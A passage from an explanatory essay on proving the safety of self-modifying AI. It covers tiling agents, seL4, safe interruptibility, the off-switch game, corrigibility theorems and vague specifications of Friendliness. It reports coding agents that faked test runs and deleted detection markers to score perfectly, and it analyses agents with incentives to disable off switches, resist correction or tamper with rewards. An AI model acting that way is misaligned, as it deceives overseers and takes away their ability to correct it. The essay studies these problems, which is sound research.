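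For the dam, the groups might be "low", "normal" and "flooding". If the new controller can lead from low or normal only to low or normal, a dam that starts at normal never floods. This proof covers any length of time and does not rely on T being trustworthy. Steinhardt pointed out that such methods had worked very well on fairly complex programs. He suggested that the AI could instead require every proposed change to come with a proof of safety.

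Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started with this last suggestion. The list of moves is easy to draw up for a controller that stays as it is. If the controller can replace itself, the list has to include whatever every later version might do, even a millionth version built on principles that the first one can't understand. Only a general argument can cover every version, namely that each one builds only safe successors because its predecessor built it that way. Löb's theorem blocks that kind of argument.

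Steinhardt wanted to see a concrete system that ran into the obstacle, because his work on verification suggested that real systems wouldn't. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic case, because nobody could write down a realistic self-rewriting AI. Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but thought that a person running as a computer program who tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own mind would either lose their values along the way or stop for lack of confidence. Only formal proof seemed to offer enough confidence for so many changes. This is the argument about accumulating risk again, so the importance of the obstacle depends on how strong that argument is.

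Later constructions give Steinhardt some support, since they get past the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post from 2017, a program X accepts a successor Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X doesn't lose on its first step, so Y can't lose in one step either. X hands over to Y, so X can't lose in two steps, which means that Y can't lose in two, and so on. X can accept a copy of itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. X doesn't have to prove that arithmetic is reliable to do this, though the reader still has to trust arithmetic. The post leaves open how far the idea generalises.

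In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) changed the condition in a different way. His program proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future, rather than proving safety itself. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "T proves it" to "it is true", so the program leaves that step to whoever decides to trust T. Payor said that the idea wasn't new and expected it to be brittle.

These two results and the κ method use different rules for approving successors, so even a designer who insists on proof doesn't have to adopt any particular one. Any single theorem about the obstacle constrains a design less as people find more ways around it.

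### Agents that weigh probabilities

An AI in the real world will have to act on probabilities, and the results about proof don't carry over easily. A child can rely on what its parent proved, because new information can't invalidate a valid proof, but it may reject a plan that its parent rated highly if later observations change the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left this case open. In the same year Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which removed the original obstacle but didn't show that such agents tile.

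*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems about agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. It starts from the observation that an agent using some decision procedures would choose to replace them with others.

Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying then just loses it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues study *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Such an agent pays the $10 and has no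 reason to rewrite itself.

This constrains the design's decision rule. An agent that may face such problems and can modify itself beforehand will replace a rule that refuses to pay. But many different programs could implement the same rule.

Demski and colleagues first consider a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, all at once. They assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it computes. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder and then behave just as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are worth the same in a fair world, so the robot never strictly prefers the one that rewires it. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single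 calculation has no later self to trust.

In the second version, the agent works out each response when it needs it. This is more realistic, but the agent can now fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a green and a red button, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability p that it presses red the other time, then pressing red is worth 5p dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever p is above two-thirds, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

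The theorem for this version therefore has to assume that such traps don't arise. It also assumes a finer-grained kind of fairness and an agent that knows its own decision rule. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't set off another modification, a restriction that Demski and colleagues call "obviously severe". The agent must also either estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, or overestimate that value. They compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

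A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, then a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. If ε is 2 units of utility, for example, the agent can't see an apparent gain of 20, but it might still rewrite itself for an apparent gain of 1. The agent would become stable only if the error shrank as the agent learned.

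Even the full theorem shows only that the agent doesn't *strictly prefer* to modify itself. If keeping a safeguard and removing it had exactly equal utility, the agent could do either without contradicting the theorem. Designers would have to make sure that the agent's utility function gave the safeguard positive value, which returns them to the problem of what to put in that function.

Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile alone, because the argument that it lasts relies on other facts about the agent, which must also last. Researchers therefore typically end up asking whether a whole abstract architecture tiles. The hardware can vary as long as it runs the software faithfully. A finished theory of this kind would thus constrain an AI's main parts considerably and its code very little. It would still be a sufficiency theorem. Demski and colleagues describe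 their proofs as preliminary sketches and say that such theorems are still far from being useful as practical advice.

### Keeping the judge fixed

Three years before the Löbian obstacle was named, Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, suggested avoiding most of it by letting an AI rewrite nearly everything except the parts that decide which rewrites to accept. A Chinese friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent outside it to nag it about its original goals, and Goertzel realised that his design already had one.

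The parent is a Goal Evaluator, a separate system that rates every possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. A fixed Metaprogram runs the search for improvements to three other parts. The Operating Program controls what the AI does, the Predictor estimates what a candidate Operating Program would lead to, and the Searcher looks for better programs of every kind. A fixed Tester scores each candidate Predictor on how well it would have forecast the AI's own recorded past. The Metaprogram then installs the Operating Program whose predicted results the Goal Evaluator rates highest. The goal includes preserving this whole arrangement.

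Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its arrangement and its goal if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and then put it aside. A finished proof would give a sufficiency theorem that heavily constrains the architecture, since it would assume seven named parts, counting the database of the AI's past, with definite connections between them. The Searcher, the Predictor and the Operating Program could contain almost anything.

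The plan is attractive because the component that approves rewrites never has to approve its own replacement, so it never needs the general self-trust that Löb's theorem denies it. But the plan depends heavily on its assumption about hardware. An Operating Program that controls robots could interfere with the hardware too, and a commenter told Goertzel that the first thing to prove was that the AI wouldn't tamper with its own reward. Goertzel answered that it could do so only by changing the arrangement or the evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would cover tampering. He is right, as long as the proof doesn't assume that the hardware is safe from the AI. The fixed Tester is also a weak point, because it judges Predictors on the past, and a Predictor with an excellent record may still be wrong about a world that the AI has begun to transform.

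Goertzel thought that keeping a formally defined goal through self-modification was probably not very hard under these restrictions, and that the hard problem was the Goal Evaluator. It would have to update the goal as the world changed while keeping to the goal's spirit, which is very subjective. If the evaluator had the same design as the AI, it would need its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or some fixed code. Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view, estimating in 2013 that stability would take 90% of the work. They differed partly because they allowed the AI to rewrite different amounts of itself.

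### Benchmark scores in place of proofs

When a reader asked Goertzel how his proposal related to the Gödel machine, he called Schmidhuber's design "obviously infeasible". In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is an improvement, which they considered impossible in practice for most changes. Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, and it modifies its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and archives the versions that still work, including mediocre ones, because a poor version sometimes has good descendants.

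After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all of the gain came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files.

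The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a successor from a group that includes Schmidhuber, chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants have done rather than by their own scores. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, its score rose from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin version reached 53.3% and used more than twice as much computing time. The final scores differ by only two tasks, so the reduction in computing time is the more convincing result.

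No theorem shows that any of these rewrites was safe or even useful, and future self-improving AI need not resemble these systems. Still, the existing systems' layout is close to Goertzel's. In the Darwin version, the agent rewrites its own code, but a fixed outer program manages the archive and picks which agent to change next, and a fixed benchmark fills the parent's role.

The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and forged the output to match. The researchers set the system to reduce this behaviour, which they measured using markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so there was nothing left to detect. A proof requirement wouldn't have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose utility function counted the same markers could have correctly proved that deleting them would raise its utility.

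## Where proof has already shaped code and learning algorithms

Engineers have built an operating-system kernel around a proof, though nobody has done the same for a self-modifying AI. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undo the security of every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that a small general-purpose kernel always follows its specification, provided that the compiler, assembly code and hardware work correctly. They also recorded how they changed the kernel to make the proof possible.

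### A kernel designed for its proof

seL4 has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 in assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions. Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. The executable specification, which a tool translated from a working prototype, describes how. The C code is what runs. They proved that everything the C code can do is allowed by the executable specification, and that everything the executable specification can do is allowed by the abstract one. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready to run. The executable version picks by priority and makes threads of equal priority take turns. It conforms to the abstract version because the thread it picks is always ready to run.

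The proof fills 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and took about 20 person-years. About 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into the proof work specific to seL4, while designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. Most of the labour went into invariants. seL4 needed more than 150, compared with one for Hoare's division program, and every operation in the kernel had to preserve them. One kind of invariant requires each link in a list to point to the right neighbour. Any code that writes to memory might break such a link, so the proof has to cover all of that code.

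The designers therefore tried to limit what any piece of code could affect. They gave up several features of C, including function calls through pointers and the goto statement, which jumps to another place in the code. The most far-reaching restriction barred programmers from taking the memory address of a local variable, which C programmers often do to return large results. The proof could then assume that nothing outside a function would alter its local variables.

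They also limited concurrency. If a kernel can pause partway through an operation and let something else run, the proof has to show that whatever ran in between preserved the conditions the rest of the operation depends on. The proved version of seL4 runs on a single processor and ignores interrupts, which are signals from devices that need handling, during most operations. In a few long operations, it checks for a waiting interrupt at chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation, which re-establishes those conditions.

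Klein and colleagues moved all decisions about which program gets which memory out of the kernel. The kernel checks only that new objects lie within free memory and don't overlap, so they had to prove that this mechanism works, but not that anyone uses it sensibly. They acknowledged that users must still trust the program that makes the decisions, though it could be verified separately.

These choices also had reasons other than proof. The designers adopted the memory scheme mainly to guarantee how much memory the kernel would use, and some related kernels had limited concurrency in a similar way to save memory. The record of changes shows more clearly what the proof required. While proving that the two specifications matched, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes corrected mistakes, and the rest only made the proof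 easier. Proving the C code then exposed 144 defects and led to another 54 changes that helped the proof.

The seL4 kernel lost little speed. Programs on such a kernel interact by sending messages through it, so message time is the most important measure of its performance. A one-way message took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on a comparable kernel with a hand-written assembly routine, a difference of about 9%. The fast C routine used for seL4's measurement had not yet been verified, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a verified version in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, had to simplify its kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower.

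Although seL4 lost little speed, later changes to it could require a lot of new proof work. When the designers added an operation that combined several existing ones, they adjusted the proof in less than a week. Adding a single-use permission for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work, because the kernel now created and deleted permissions in places where the old invariants had ruled this out. A self-modifying AI that had to justify every rewrite with a proof would face similar differences in effort. It might easily justify speeding up one routine, but a small change to something that the rest of the code relied on might take too much proof work to be worthwhile.

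None of this makes seL4's design compulsory, since the restrictions came from a provability requirement and other designs might be just as correct.

### Changing one term in a learning rule

Proofs about learning agents have so far covered much simpler systems than seL4, but one of them identifies which term in an algorithm has to change. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop an agent from learning to avoid its off switch. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Working outside therefore yields an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator would prefer it to carry boxes.

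Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Given the agent's history so far, interruptions included, the test compares the reward it would earn from then on if left alone with the reward the best possible policy would earn. The gap must shrink to zero over time. Early in training, some interruptions must fail to take effect, or the agent might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. The chance that an interruption works must then rise towards 1.

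Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, made up of the reward r just received and the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

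Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent actually takes next)

Here s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and stepping outside brings no immediate reward. Once the robot is outside, carrying boxes is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0. Staying indoors is worth 6. Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 0.9 × 10 = 9, even when it rains, because the rule uses the best action available outside. Sarsa's target is 9 when it's dry and 0 when the operator shuts the robot down, an average of 4.5. So a Q-learning robot will keep going out, while a Sarsa robot will learn to stay in.

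Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Their repaired version, Safe-Sarsa, changes only the learning update. Instead of the action the agent actually takes next, the update uses one drawn from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption. When a robot carrying boxes is interrupted because of rain, the update still uses the value of carrying boxes.

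The theorems about Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a program could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They left open whether algorithms that adjust an agent's policy directly can be repaired the same way. They also assumed the operator had already written a correct reward function, which is the hardest part of Friendliness.

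Even when all the conditions hold, safe interruptibility only makes the agent indifferent to the switch. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to disable the switch or protect it. If the shortest route to the boxes meant driving over the switch's cable, the robot would ignore the damage to the cable when choosing its route.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a robot that would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their game, the robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

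Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the other two choices are worth:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 4 because the person will block the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

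Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1 deferring is worth 5, still better than acting. At e = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot does best to ignore the person. With equal stakes, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess, which here is wrong 40% of the time. A robot that was 99% sure of its action would not defer to anyone who was wrong more than 1% of the time.

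Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favorable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Within the game, the result constrains design. A robot that maximises expected value and is certain what an action is worth has no reason to defer to a fallible person. Designers therefore have to leave the robot uncertain about its objective and make it treat people's choices as evidence. But more uncertainty isn't always better, because an underconfident robot is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

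Private information causes a different difficulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Code for the new system would crash the old one. If the assistant always waits for approval, a person with the old system does best to refuse every time, which also blocks code that would have worked. Even if the person is perfectly rational, both can do best when the assistant sometimes acts without waiting.

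### After the robot has learned enough

In the original game, the robot can find out what the person wants only by waiting for a decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. Suppose instead that the robot could disable the switch, study the person until it knew whether the action was worth +10 or −10, and then act only if the value was +10. This plan is worth 6 on average, while deferring to a person who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 5.5.

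Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Once an AI has learned everything it usefully can about its goal, people have nothing left to teach it about that goal, so it has no reason to defer to them. An AI that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

In the example, the robot that studied the person would do exactly what the person wanted. The objection matters if the AI's rule for inferring people's values from their behaviour is wrong. After considering all the evidence, the AI might then settle on a goal that people would hate, and it would resist attempts to correct the rule.

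Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the right goal a probability of zero. An AI that began with a broad range of possible goals would converge gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. If continuing to observe people was guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with an AI doing so without permission. If it wasn't, the AI would have a reason to ask. He also argued that if the AI's final goal was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

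Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may happen long before it is certain. It then does whatever scores best on average across the goals it still considers possible. He expected this average to be far from human values for any rule people currently know how to write.

Russell is right that evidence can't lead an AI to a goal it has ruled out, or reliably away from a goal that fits the evidence best. But considering a broad range of goals is not enough, because if two goals predict the same human behaviour, the AI can't learn which is correct by watching people. Russell's reply therefore succeeds if the AI's initial assumptions include the right goal and connect it to behaviour in the right way. The theorem takes those assumptions as given, and nobody has shown how to write them for a realistic AI.

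A small programming error can break them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an action that is worth 2 to a person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. A safe alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of the robots, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the −50 becomes +54. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person does. Faulty robots therefore cause the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case. Since the person can gain at most 2, they would do better not to use the robot at all.

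Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, so that it doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. The person first orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Engineers would then need to verify only one small module instead of everything the robot believes about human values, much as the seL4 team concentrated its effort on the kernel. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the switch works, the loss returns.

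A later theorem rules out agents that simply maximise a single stream of reward, if they must also be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five conditions for corrigibility that MIRI researchers and Armstrong proposed ten years earlier, including that an agent should shut down when told to and should not interfere with the shutdown button. It considers a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off, for a reward of zero from then on, or tamper with its rewards to make them permanently very high. No agent of the single-reward kind can meet all five conditions throughout that class. Designers who want all five therefore have to change how the agent represents its goals, however they write the rest of the code. This is closer to a necessity theorem than anything in the seL4 project, though it doesn't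 establish what should replace the single reward.

### Proofs that AI writes

When a proof takes 20 person-years, designers will go to great lengths to make it easier. Language models have quickly reduced that work. An early attempt with GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems from the seL4 project. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 52% success rate on 660 seL4 theorems, using a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The two sets of theorems differed, so the figures aren't an exact measure of progress. The model also received each theorem's statement, relevant definitions and supporting results, and working those out had been much of the original team's job. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described a case where two reasoning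 models identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but couldn't correctly apply a proof command the project relies on.

Models had already become good at writing programs together with their proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code that provably met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. On an older set of Dafny verification tasks, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

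By October 2026, AI was verifying software in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude worked with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that the proofs run to 180 million lines. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, more than seven times the length of the whole seL4 proof.

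Mathematicians have seen a similar change. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post also warns that readers need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

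Some success rates for software also mean less than they seem to. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated a published method for generating Dafny programs with a newer model. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the answers to a set of simple programming problems, but about 95% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had checked properties such as whether they would finish, but not whether they would give the right answer. The model was not at fault, because the method's instructions had never asked for such a statement.

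Vempaty and colleagues' system always requires a specification, yet about 15% of its verified programs on the VeriContest benchmark still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak. For example, if the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 will pass. VeriContest also scores models on the whole task, from a problem in ordinary language to a verified program. On its LeetCode-style problems, the best published score had been 5.5%, and Vempaty and colleagues reached 7.8% under somewhat different conditions. Models do far better when they are given the specification.

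### Does cheap proof make simple designs unnecessary?

The 123 libraries are good evidence that it sometimes does. Their programmers did not write them with proof in mind, and the proofs cover compiled code, which is full of the jumps and memory addresses that Hoare found troublesome. A designer who wants only this kind of guarantee no longer has to avoid those features.

A proved program doesn't have to be slow, either. Lean now comes with an additional proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close expert supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that this checker executes 31% fewer instructions than the official one on Lean's main library of mathematics. An unproved checker written from scratch might be faster still.

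If proofs took less labour, later changes would also be easier. If AI cut that labour to a hundredth, the reply permission that took the seL4 team a person-year would take two or three working days, and few designers would give up a useful feature to avoid so little work.

But the libraries' proofs establish particular security properties, whereas seL4's specification describes everything the kernel does. People still have to decide whether such a specification describes what they want, and a complicated design usually needs a complicated specification. seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the question, but the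 results on VeriContest fit their view. If they are right, designers may care less about whether their code is simple and more about whether they can describe simply what it does.

No amount of computing power will produce a valid proof of a false statement, such as the claim that ordinary Sarsa is safely interruptible, or that an agent with a single stream of reward meets all five conditions for corrigibility in every environment the 2025 theorem covers. In such cases, a designer has to change the algorithm or try to prove a weaker property.

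## How to tell a precise account of Friendliness from one that only looks precise

AI can now write proofs easily, but people still have to state what the proofs should establish. If the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list leaves something out, a careful reader can spot the gap. In an account of Friendliness, a word such as "wants", "values" or "benefit" can hide such a gap even from a careful reader. *Conceptual fudging* means using an undefined or suggestively named term in place of the difficult part of an account that looks precise. It doesn't require dishonesty, because the term often misleads the author first.

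The term "Friendly AI" has been defined in ways that are not equivalent. *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”* ("tabooing" a word means restating an idea without it) contrasts two definitions. The Singularity Institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are beneficial on the whole, while a paper by Yudkowsky described an AI with specified motivations. An AI with slightly flawed motives might still do good on the whole, and one with exactly the motives its builders specified might do great harm. An argument that starts from one definition and ends with the other therefore doesn't establish its conclusion.

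### Programs named after abilities

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) attacked researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts had. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. He proposed that the researcher call it G0034 instead, and then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

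McDermott criticized a program that represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. He renamed the second symbol G1073 and found the result much less impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky made the test stricter by renaming every symbol, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether that was about happiness, hamburgers or apples. All the content had been in the English words, and the program had no way to recover it.

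Hoare's division program passes the same test. If someone renames the remainder G1 and the quotient G2, the loop still takes 17 and 5 and ends with G1 = 2 and G2 = 3. The original names help the reader, but a patient observer could work out from the arithmetic alone that the program divides, and which variable is the remainder and which the quotient.

The test can also show that a program has real content of the wrong kind. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose innate emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". A simple machine would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its judgements would then serve as the reward for a more intelligent machine. Renaming "love" as G1 leaves this mechanism intact, but the mechanism is a classifier connected to a reward, and it leads to something like the tiny smiley faces in Yudkowsky's example.

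Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. After a program outscored people on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Language models have improved a lot since then, but a benchmark's name is still no evidence of what it measures. A developer who reports a high score on an "honesty" test has to show that the test measures honesty.

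### A tool that only makes suggestions

In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which displays information and leaves the decision to its user. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In a conversation with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he had outlined a very powerful tool AI in pseudocode. His steps are on the left below, with neutral names on the right.

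| Karnofsky's outline | The same outline, renamed |
|---|---|
| `construct_utility_function` turns the user's input into a utility function | F turns the input into U |
| `prediction_function` gives the outcome of each possible action | G gives an o for each a in the set S |
| The program scores each outcome and keeps the best action | The program computes U(o) and keeps the a with the highest number |
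| `report` presents that action to the user | H does something with that a |

The outline on the right is only a loop that scores every member of a set and keeps the best one. The same loop could choose chess moves or houses to burgle. H could show a plan on a screen or carry it out, so the renamed outline no longer distinguishes a tool from an agent, as the original was meant to.

Karnofsky's notes openly described F as a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants, and G as human-quality prediction on better hardware. Programmers often name a function before they write it, which does no harm until someone treats the function as finished. Anyone who argues that such an AI would be safe is treating F and G as finished.

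In his reply, Yudkowsky identified four "magical" components, by which he meant that nobody had explained how they worked. The AI would have to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan and explain it to the user.

Even with perfect versions of F and G, the planner would still be missing, because the loop would take far too long to finish. A plan with ten steps and 100 options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. A real planner has to skip most of them, and how it chooses which to skip affects which plans it finds. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict the result of a given sequence of moves, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or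 fewer.

Just calling H `report` leaves out details needed to see two possible faults. Suppose the program gets credit for giving the user accurate predictions and for solving the stated problem. One reader imagined a patient asking such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead gets credit only for good results, it may tell the patient something false that happens to lead to the right treatment.

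Yudkowsky's reply shows that the outline gives no reason to believe a tool AI would be safe, not that it would be dangerous. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. Today's language models do much of what F and H were supposed to do, but their makers achieved this through training and still can't write either function down.

### Extrapolated volition as a specification

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's own candidate for the goal of a Friendly AI, does little better when its terms are renamed. It depends on a process that takes a person's brain and the relevant facts and works out what the person would want with more knowledge and more thought. Yudkowsky warned that a process named a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" may not do this. The same name could be given to a process that imagines a man called Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the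 plant's leaves.

With neutral names, the proposal is to apply G1 to every human brain, combine the results with G2 and act on the output. Yudkowsky did give examples that an acceptable G1 must get right. In one, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so G1 should return box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds a person who sincerely wants to outlaw green shoes for the good of others, but who would give up the idea after seeing a printout of their emotions that revealed bitterness towards people who wear them.

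These examples rule out the potted plant, but many processes could handle the diamond and the shoes correctly and still disagree elsewhere. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky works out what Fred would want with less hatred and concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Another process might keep the hatred and discard the belief. To choose between them, Yudkowsky appeals to how Fred would wish to be extrapolated, but finding that out already requires an extrapolation process. He recognised this and wrote that the first version must be "well-defined in an engineering sense". He left open whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result.

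G2 has a similar gap. In Yudkowsky's account, a wish counts for more when more people share it and when they hold it more strongly, so a strong wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak wish of 60%. That description fits formulas that give opposite results. Suppose 60 people favour a rule with strength 1 and 10 people oppose it with strength 5. The rule wins by 60 to 50 if the AI adds up the strengths, but loses by 250 to 60 if it squares them first.

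Even the word "coherent" has caused confusion. Yudkowsky explained that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and keep options open on the rest. He said the word doesn't mean that the wishes will agree. In the discussion of *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, one participant still found it unclear what this means, and noted that some recent accounts drop the word.

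Yudkowsky called his definition of coherent extrapolated volition "poetic" and his measures of agreement and uncertainty ad hoc, so he wasn't really fudging. But it is fudging to say later that an AI will be safe because its builders will give it coherent extrapolated volition.

### MetaEthical.AI

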